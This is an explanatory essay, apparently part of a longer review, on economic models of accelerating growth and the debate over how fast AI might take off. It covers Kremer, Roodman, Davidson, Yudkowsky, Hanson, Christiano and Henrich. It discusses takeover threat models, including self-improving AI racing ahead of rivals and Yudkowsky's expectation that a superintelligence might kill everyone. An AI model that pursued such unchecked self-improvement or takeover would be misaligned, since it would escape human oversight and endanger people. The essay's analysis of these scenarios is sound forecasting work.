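The formula leaves out delay. It treats innovation as a continuous flow that reaches the whole world at once, whereas real inventions take time to make and adopt. Roodman illustrates the difference with an economy that moves in steps of one generation. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People then have four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2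 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. In the next generation, each input grows by 36, to 42, and output reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49, but it never becomes infinite, because a century contains a limited number of steps.

The model also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of them that the economy uses up as it grows, the takeoff came about a thousand years earlier, because the economy had more to work with. Output then collapsed as the resources ran down. He sees this as more a warning about instability than a forecast, because people in the model never change their behaviour as resources become scarce.

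Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, draw a similar lesson from their own estimate of 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change to a different regime, and suggest that the slowing of population growth since 1970 means the change has already begun. On that reading, the curve shows roughly when the old pattern must end, but not whether growth will then be faster or slower.

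### Richer people stopped having more children

The old pattern ended because richer people began to have fewer children. For most of history, people who could feed more children had more surviving children, but this relationship reversed in the industrial era. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

Kremer had included this possibility in the fuller version of his model. Technology can improve faster and faster, but population growth is limited by how many children people can raise. Technology eventually outpaces population, and income per person rises instead of returning to its old level. With higher wages, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. They also invest more in each child's education, and fertility falls. The wealth produced by the feedback loop therefore ends it. Population growth had already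 been slowing for two decades when Kremer wrote, so he was explaining the change rather than predicting it. His straight line would put population growth above 4 per cent a year at today's eight billion people, compared with an actual rate of about 1 per cent.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break in this feedback loop to about 1880 in the leading economies. After that, more output still led to more capital and better technology, but no longer to more people. Capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Since 1900, growth in income per person in these economies has shown no sign of speeding up.

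Income per person in the United States kept growing at much the same pace even as population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. The usual explanation is that a rising share of people went into research. The world's research effort grew roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, but technological progress stayed about constant because each advance took more work than the last. The share of people who do research cannot keep rising forever, so Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible if nothing replaces population growth.

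### Copies in place of children

AI could replace human population growth in the feedback loop. A researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, and people no longer have more children as they get richer. A company with an AI system that can do a researcher's work can run another copy as soon as it has the computing hardware. More output buys more hardware, which runs more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further. This is Kremer's loop, with AI systems in place of people and no biological limit on how fast they can multiply.

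Davidson uses this argument to assess the chance of "explosive growth", which he defines as gross world product rising by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years. His argument requires AI that can substitute very effectively for people in research and in producing ordinary goods and services. He reasons that, with such AI, we should by default expect growth to accelerate again, as it did before 1880.

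His second argument comes from models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. In those models, each added machine increases output by less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit goes away, and so do the diminishing returns. Most of these models then produce explosive growth, even though economists didn't design them to explain acceleration.

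The third argument does not depend on a theory of why growth accelerated. Annual growth in world product first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Steady growth over the 120 years since then is not a good reason to rule out 30 per cent. But the argument cannot show that another rise is likely, or when it would come.

Few economists expected explosive growth when Davidson wrote. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert gave at least a 90 per cent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. The experts were shown only twentieth-century figures and were not asked about advanced AI, so their answers show their default expectations rather than their view of the argument. Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Much depends on whether a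 few tasks that only people can do would hold back the rest of the economy.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a related claim about technology instead of output. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929.

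Their calculation uses a standard formula for how research turns into technology:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that a hundred times the effort brings only about thirty times the progress. The 2.4 reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Both values come from earlier work on American growth since 1930, although the 0.75 is closer to an assumption than a measurement. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, as it roughly has, the formula gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. The unit of progress is a century of growth at that rate.

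Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to rise to about 600 times its starting level by the end of the decade. Effort must first jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times as fast, then grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace as ideas become harder to find.

Human researchers could never supply a 600-fold increase in research effort, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that from AI. Based on trends up to early 2025, they estimated that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, roughly tenfold from running models more efficiently and 2.5-fold from additional hardware. Their conservative scenario starts when AI research effort equals that of all human researchers. It assumes that the computing power used to train models stops growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Effort then grows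 fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and the formula gives more than three hundred years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort continues to grow 25-fold a year.

These large margins depend on extending the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, from a period when research effort grew about twentyfold to a decade in which it grows by a factor of millions. A footnote in the paper uses a less favorable formula, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which each doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. With it, the ten-million-fold increase makes progress about thirteen times as fast by the end of the decade. That adds up to only about seventy years of progress over the ten years, even before accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this formula their case "no longer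 seems clear".

They also count progress as an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly while drug trials and particle physics barely speed up, and the average might still come to a century of progress in a decade. Such a decade would be a leap in knowledge, but whether it would also be a leap in economic growth depends on how much of the new knowledge people could use in that time.

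### Do these results need exact numbers?

Critics have long objected that the results of such models depend on exact values nobody has reason to believe. In 1992 the economist Charles Jones raised this objection to the research equation in Kremer's simple model, calling it arbitrary to assume that existing technology helps new invention in strict proportion. If it helps even slightly less, a population of constant size makes slower and slower progress, and technology can grow steadily only while the population grows.

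Kremer accepted the point but showed that his loop does not depend on the exact value. Even if existing technology gave inventors no help, the population growth rate would still rise in proportion to population to the power of two-thirds, instead of one, so growth would accelerate a little less sharply.

Roodman argues that the objection applies to steady growth instead. In his model, every input, including people and technology, grows by reinvesting output. Growth is steady only if the model's numbers are exactly right, and a slight change to any of them makes growth either speed up without limit or die away. Economists normally get steady growth by assuming that population or technology grows at a fixed rate, which their models do not explain.

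Explosive growth, by contrast, occurs across a wide range of values. In Roodman's example, a tenth of production depends on land and other fixed resources. Growth still explodes unless each doubling of technology cuts what a given research budget adds to it by a factor of more than 500. Data for the United States since 1930 suggest that ideas do become harder to find, but by a factor of about 8 per doubling.

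That margin shrinks fast as the fixed part of production grows. If the fixed part were a quarter instead of a tenth, the limit under Roodman's condition would be a factor of 8, which matches the American estimate. Work that AI could not do would count towards the fixed part as long as the population stayed constant. Roodman's reply is therefore convincing for the distant past, when population responded to output, and for a future in which AI does nearly all the work. It is weaker for an economy in which people still do a quarter of the work.

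The date of an explosion depends heavily on the value of *B*. An economy growing at 3 per cent reaches infinity in 61 years if *B* is 0.55, but in 333 years if *B* is 0.1. With the lower value, the acceleration would be hard to tell from ordinary good fortune for the first century.

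## The case that new cognitive capacity drives the largest leaps

In the models of Hanson, Kremer and Roodman, growth speeds up while the human brain stays the same. When such models include AI, they mostly treat it as extra researchers who are easy to copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that this leaves out the most important factor, improvement of the mind itself. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in further gains, but could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign the way they thought. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could make all of these changes to itself, so its growth should be steeper than any in the human record.

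On this view, the emergence of humans is the best precedent, and farming and industry are weak guides. Hanson had listed all three as great transitions. In a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that farming "sets too low a standard" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He sees only two real breaks in how quickly complex designs have appeared on Earth: the start of natural selection and the arrival of human intelligence. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

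Yudkowsky is also sceptical that growth would explode without smarter minds. If human brains stayed as they are and nothing smarter appeared, he finds it plausible that this century would bring roughly as much technological change as the last one. He therefore disagrees with the feedback-loop theorists as well as with Hanson.

### Three multipliers

Good assumed in 1965 that better machines would go on designing better ones. Yudkowsky asks how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment would be, and he uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to explain the question. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The multiplier *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For a mind, *k* would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. The table shows the gains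 in the four rounds after a first gain of 100 units, for three illustrative values of *k*.

| *k* | Yudkowsky's name for the case | Gain in each round | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Intelligence fizzle | 100, 80, 64, 51, 41 | All the gains together never exceed 500 |
| 1.02 | Intelligence combustion | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 | The gain per round doubles every 35 rounds |
| 2 | Intelligence explosion | 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 | The gain per round doubles every round |

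The argument that AI self-improvement would fizzle out is that many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step forward. Suppose *w* units of work improve an AI by the base-10 logarithm of *w*, so 1,000 units bring a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain raises it only to log(1,003), or about 3.0013, and further rounds don't change the first four decimal places. People might then build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies achieved little more than one.

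The case for combustion is that the world economy has behaved for decades as if *k* were slightly above one. Its many clever people reinvest what they discover, and growth has neither died away nor exploded. AI systems would join them as additional workers, and growth would rise gradually as those systems became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

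An explosion requires short rounds as well as a large multiplier. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, but its neutron level doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, rewriting its own software or renting more computers would be a short round, while building a chip factory would be a long one. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that returns 1.001 times its value every hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. Reinvested hourly, the first grows about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expects an AI to use up the quick improvements in software before it waits for better chips.

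The philosopher David Chalmers stated the condition for an explosion differently, as what he called the proportionality thesis. In the version that Yudkowsky quotes, a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133. If each percentage increase is instead only half the one before, the machines score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and so on, and never reach 122.

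But no such scale exists. A scale that spaced the same machines differently could turn equal percentage gains into shrinking ones, so the thesis is definite only when applied to something people can measure, such as the time a research project takes. When Paul Christiano asked Yudkowsky in 2021 whether one could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky himself asked what the graph's vertical axis would be.

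### What hominid brains are taken to show

In 2013 there was no AI that kept improving itself, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. By his dates, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second interval would have been 32 million years. He concedes that the names of fossil species do not mark equal steps in intelligence, but he claims more broadly that brain size, tools and signs of language advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace.

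His argument about brain size starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's design so that it can do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew instead, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. Each improvement to an AI's software might likewise make extra hardware more useful, and extra hardware might make software improvements more useful.

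This shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans comes from better design, so the fourfold growth in brain size is little guide to what size alone can do. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, which suggests that selection for sheer size had weakened by then. Thinking well also doesn't always lead to more descendants; von Neumann had one child. On the other hand, a hominid only slightly cleverer than its rivals may have attracted far more mates, an advantage that an AI slightly better at chemistry doesn't get.

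A sceptic could say that returns did diminish, but that selection on brains became so intense that it hid the decline. Yudkowsky replies with two formulas from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*, then

chance that it spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations needed = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, it has a 0.6 per cent chance and needs 8,750 generations, or over 200,000 years for a species like ours. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped. He accepts that selection on brains probably intensified, and that this alone could explain why brain growth seems to speed up. The formulas therefore support only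 the weaker claim that returns did not fall sharply.

Luck is another possible explanation. Intelligence may be extremely hard to evolve, but on planets where it never evolved there is nobody to notice. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar times on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. If intelligence required several very improbable steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history. The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took only a few million years, which is too short for it to have been one of those steps.

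Even if evolution could improve brains easily, engineers might find it hard to improve AI, but Yudkowsky expects them to have an easier time than evolution did. Engineers can aim at a design whose half-finished versions are useless, such as a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has almost never produced. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach the human level.

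AI has since developed in a way that makes this ladder harder to apply. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as less deeply general than a chimpanzee, yet better than one at a wide range of problems that can be put into text. A system with such uneven abilities has no single place on the ladder between mouse and human. The time it needs to match people at one task is therefore weak evidence of the time it needs for the rest.

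Some of the human advantage also comes from language and shared culture, a gain that a species may be able to make only once. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed every such threshold.

### Causes instead of curves

Yudkowsky once asked the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once minds with a billion times the computing power were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of such minds.

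Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, since chips improve because engineers work on them. If engineers who think at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, then engineers who run on those computers should take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after. The doubling times add up to 36 months, at which point speed would be infinite. He does not believe the numbers, and he expects better software to matter more than faster chips. But he thinks progress would accelerate unless chips became much harder to improve just when AI took over the research. He also thinks minds could run much faster than ours. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a mind running a million times faster than ours could do as much thinking in about 21 hours as a person could do in the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing.

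Yudkowsky supports the method with a lesson from economics. For years, American unemployment had tended to fall when inflation rose, a pattern called the Phillips curve. When policymakers tried to exploit it by accepting higher inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model the decisions that produce such a curve, because the curve may not hold when policy changes. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, growth curves produced by human brains may not apply to different kinds of brains.

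Hanson prefers the outside view, psychologists' term for judging a case by the record of similar cases rather than by its details. For example, people who plan their Christmas shopping in detail finish later than they predict, and they would predict more accurately if they asked when they finished last year. In the posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson adds that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to a distant future.

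The outside view, which forecasts a new case from similar past ones, works well when the resemblance is close. For superintelligence, people disagree about which past cases to use. Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law and Hanson with the start of farming, while a participant in one online discussion compared it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Yudkowsky takes this disagreement as a sign that all of them are extrapolating too far.

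His criticism is a convincing reason not to assume that an old trend will continue. It is less useful for predicting the new trend, and he concedes that his own model gave only "vague qualitative predictions". Some of the facts he lists also point towards low returns. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that large research communities waste the effort of each additional member, which copies of an AI might avoid. If the real reason is instead that discoveries keep getting harder, AIs doing research will face the same problem.

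Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about which effects matter most. Hanson's model of machine intelligence uses emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, which mainly add workers. Yudkowsky thinks the number of minds matters least, their size and speed matter more, and the quality of their design matters most, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. When Hanson read a draft, he replied that leaving these effects out of a formal model did not mean he thought them negligible.

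### Many small insights

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was that improvements seldom come from one place. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed such a programme for computers in 1962. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse its audience had seen. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small group of AI minds would do better.

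He also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and others that hold the leader back, such as leaks of information. He argued that farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information had come to leak more easily. In their exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on the whole list. Yudkowsky suggested several more conditions, including how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought these two helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart, whose mouse made his researchers a little faster but no smarter, had not.

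In 2013 Yudkowsky compared the spread of knowledge between countries with the spread of genes between species. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with hominids in this way, because hominid genes did not spread to them. Whether one AI could leave the rest behind thus depends on whether improvements to AI spread between projects, as knowledge does between countries, or remain where they arose, as hominid genes did. He thought AI designs at the time varied so much that projects could trade little of what they learned.

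That has changed in Hanson's favour. The leading developers now build on the same family of neural networks, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and several companies have models of similar ability. But this mostly affects who would lead an intelligence explosion. If improvements spread quickly and *k* is well above one, the explosion could happen across the whole industry at once.

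### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" challenges the hominid argument most directly. He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to build a civilisation was a side effect that could appear abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should find the useful parts of general intelligence early and improve them step by step. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would already do a fair share of what human-level AI could do, and a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans need not recur.

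Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's argument. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture all along. The second is that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. A reader who commented on the piece grants that a few simple changes probably turned an ape into a human, but asks why engineers would overlook such changes for long. Christiano's conclusion would fail only if some change were powerful, simple and still hard to find while many companies were looking for it.

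Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that evolution's aims are irrelevant. A modest number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to forest life into one that could eventually build nuclear reactors, so a small change to some designs must bring a very wide gain. He also denied that a system with 95 per cent of another's technology must have even 10 per cent of its effect. His example was Bitcoin, since no earlier cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had handled a tenth of its transactions.

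He made the same point about self-improvement with two multipliers, 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has died out at 0.999 and reached about 22 million neutrons at 1.001. But even at 1.001, each doubling takes 693 rounds, which is 58 years if a round lasts a month and 29 days if it lasts an hour. A small step across the threshold of 1 therefore leads to sudden growth in human terms only if the rounds are very short or the multiplier keeps rising quickly.

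Yudkowsky predicted in 2013 that a self-improving AI would either stall or break through, with only a narrow range of systems making slow, steady progress in between. The prediction covers systems that improve without outside help, so current AIs, which speed up the work of human researchers, are not yet a test of it.

Christiano replied in 2021 that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as productive as they are. He would expect its usefulness to double in roughly a year at that point, and saw no reason to expect the first doubling to take ten seconds. Once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling of research speed might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all the later doublings would fit within a year, so he too expects an explosion. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects the world to see very powerful AI at work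 for some time before the explosion.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from evolution more broadly. He disputes a version in which AI training, like evolution, produces something inside the system that learns far faster than training can teach it, as human civilisation developed far faster than genes changed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to produce one, though it considers the question open.

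Yudkowsky's expectations have moved further from Hanson's since their debate. In 2021 he said that the previous five or six years of AI had surprised even him. He cited AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, as well as GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He counted GPT-3's wide range of abilities as evidence against Hanson, who had expected AI to advance one specialised field at a time.

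AlphaFold 2 also counts against one of Yudkowsky's own scenarios. In 2013 he imagined a self-improving AI solving protein structure prediction and then using custom-made proteins to build molecular factories. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that could not improve itself, solved much of the prediction problem in 2020, and no such factories followed. Designing a working molecular machine is harder than predicting a protein's shape, so an AI might still take that route, but solving structure prediction was not the threshold he had supposed.

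He no longer expects economic growth to give any warning. In 2021 he said that regulation and slow adoption would keep the effects of earlier AI small, and that growth would stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone. Ordinary growth figures therefore cannot be evidence against his view, whereas Christiano would be wrong if a takeoff came without the economy first doubling over a four-year period.

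Their disagreement about money is easier to test. Christiano expected investment in AI and computer hardware to reach trillions of dollars before a takeoff, with AI revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If AI revenues reach the trillions while people are still in charge, his model will have failed a test he accepted in advance.

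## The case that shared culture drives the leaps

Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution assumes that people outdid chimpanzees mainly because they had better brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna give most of the credit to cumulative culture. In their account, a human brain can do rather little by itself but is good at learning what earlier generations worked out. How fast a society innovates depends on how many people learn from one another and how accurately they do it. If that is right, one very clever machine may achieve much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

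### Clever people in unfamiliar places

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes an American party of 27 men under Lieutenant Isaac Strain. In 1854 they set out across the Isthmus of Darién in Panama to look for a canal route, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. They ran out of food in a forest where monkeys with far smaller brains lived comfortably. When their fishhook broke they could not make another, and they also failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They fired guns to signal to one another, but high-pitched sounds like gunshots carry badly through forest, which is why the Cuna used drums. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and the palm nuts that kept most of them alive dissolved their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team, with Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the rest.

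Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, adds the case of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. With their companion John King, they tried to live on bread made from nardoo, a water fern they had seen Aboriginal people eat. Nardoo is toxic unless it is prepared in a particular way, and they had copied the bread without learning the preparation. They ate what seemed like enough but grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, while King was taken in by the Yantruwanta, an Aboriginal group, and lived with them until a search party arrived.

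An intelligent stranger has trouble reconstructing such knowledge partly because the people who have it may not know why it works. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom.

Strain's men and the Cuna had the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows that culture is necessary but doesn't show how much brainpower matters. A chimpanzee raised among the Cuna would not have built a canoe either. The explorers were also starving, and had only weeks or months to work out what the Cuna's ancestors had learned over centuries. A much faster thinker might have done better, but would still have had to learn facts such as which toads were poisonous.

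### How knowledge outgrows the people who use it

Henrich and Muthukrishna describe how techniques can improve without an overall designer. Learners copy people who seem successful, usually with mistakes. Most mistakes make the technique worse, but a few improve it, and some learners combine techniques from two different people. The next generation copies the most successful of these versions. After enough generations, people have techniques that none of them could have invented in a lifetime.

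*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) applies this to modern inventions. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as with calculus, oxygen and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. Simultaneous discovery shows that no single genius was indispensable, but it may still have required exceptional people, such as Newton and Leibniz in the case of calculus.

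The theory also gives a different explanation for the growth in hominid brains, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that better thinking kept bringing advantages. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that brains grew because there was more and more to learn. A larger brain could store more of the available knowledge, and hominids used that knowledge to get the extra food a larger brain needs. Larger heads also made birth more dangerous, which is probably why brains stopped growing. They estimate that this happened at least 200,000 years ago, before farming, writing and industry.

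Individual intelligence still matters in this account. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's computer simulations, cumulative culture was more likely to start in a species whose members were already good at solving problems alone, because they had solutions worth copying.

### Contacts matter more than inventiveness

Henrich uses a simple model to compare the value of being inventive with the value of knowing more people. Suppose that each person has a chance *i* of inventing something useful. Anyone who doesn't invent it can observe *n* other people, and has a chance *t* of learning it from each one who has it. The share of people who end up with the invention, *p*, is then

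*p* = *i* + (1 − *i*) × (1 − (1 − *t* × *p*)ⁿ)

The last bracket is the chance of learning the invention from at least one of the *n* contacts. The table gives the solutions when *t* is 0.2.

| Contacts per person | Share with the invention if 1 person in 1,000 can invent it | Share if 1 person in 10 can invent it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 1% | 29% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 7 | 58% | 67% |
| 12 | 91% | 92% |

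Being a hundred times as inventive helps enormously when people have four contacts each but makes almost no difference when they have twelve. The change is abrupt because, with five contacts and a one-in-five chance of learning from each, each person who has the invention passes it on to one other person on average. This is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's reactor. A visitor to two equally inventive groups, one on each side of the threshold, would probably conclude that the group above it was cleverer.

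The model covers only inventions that somebody in the group can make. If *i* is zero, nothing spreads, however many contacts people have. The model gives a good reason not to explain differences between human societies by differences in intelligence, but it cannot show what a mind would add if it could invent things no person could.

Laboratory experiments support the claim that contacts matter. Volunteers learned to tie climbing knots, or to reproduce a picture with photo-editing software, from the previous "generation" of volunteers. Some had more teachers than others. By the last generation, the worst performer with more teachers was better than the best performer with fewer. When the experimenters started with a generation of experts, skill declined faster among learners with fewer teachers. However, these tasks had a known target, so they test how well people pass on and refine a skill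 more than how they invent a new one.

Evidence from American patents is closer to real innovation but harder to interpret. Patents per person in a county doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived. But railways bring customers and money as well as ideas, so patenting may have risen because inventing became more profitable. A better test came in 1924, when the United States sharply restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Patenting then fell by two-thirds in the 36 fields in which eastern Europeans had been active, and native-born Americans produced 62 per cent fewer patents.

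### What Tasmania lost

Kremer used Tasmania's isolation to argue that small populations invent less. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tries to explain how Tasmanians could also have lost skills they already had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the Bass Strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

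In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, by a typical amount *a*, but their results vary, with a spread of *b*, and a lucky few surpass their teacher. The next generation copies the best of them. With *N* learners,

change in skill per generation = *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *a*

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who surpasses the teacher, so skill rises if *N* is large enough and declines if it is too small. If *a* is eight times *b*, a group needs about 1,700 learners to maintain the skill. For a skill that is harder to copy, with *a* ten times *b*, the group needs about 12,000. The densities in Kremer's table imply that Tasmania had between about 1,200 and 5,000 people. On these illustrative numbers, Tasmanians could have kept or improved the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. This fits the archaeological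 record, in which stone tools improved slightly over the same millennia.

Archaeologists dispute both the losses and the explanation. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Henrich counts fishing among the likely losses. Bassett suggested in 2004 that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, so Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his model doesn't depend on fishing. A broader objection is that everyone in the model copies the best practitioner on the island, whereas people in small societies often learn from their parents and other relatives. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they were no longer worth the effort.

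Other critics find no reliable link between population size and tool complexity among hunter-gatherers. Defenders point to the islands of Oceania, where larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. Tasmania is therefore a plausible example of what isolation can do, but weak evidence for this mechanism.

### Steps from nothing to something

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding uses the cultural account to argue that AI will not differ from humans as humans differ from chimpanzees. He identifies two great differences between humans and chimpanzees: language that can express abstract ideas, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. He describes both as steps from zero to one, which can't be repeated. Humans already have a theory of evolution and can predict the movements of the planets, so a superintelligence could refine this knowledge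 but could not repeat the change from having no science to having some.

He concludes that people could understand a superintelligence, at least in general terms, far better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory would still apply to it. He also concludes that a single AI is unlikely to race ahead of the world suddenly, since the human advantage came from networks of people over thousands of years and not from a change in individual brains.

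A first step can happen only once, but later steps may still be enormous. By Vinding's standard, the Industrial Revolution was only an improvement, since people had been accumulating technology for hundreds of thousands of years, yet it raised the growth rate of the world economy many times over. His argument therefore does more to show that superintelligence would be comprehensible than to show that it would not bring another leap in growth.

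*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, makes a related point about thresholds. Chimpanzees are probably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't rule the forest. Greater intelligence seems to have made humans dominant only after they could accumulate knowledge. We don't know whether there is another such threshold above the human level, and a single example gives little basis for an answer.

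### How much room there is above the best chess players

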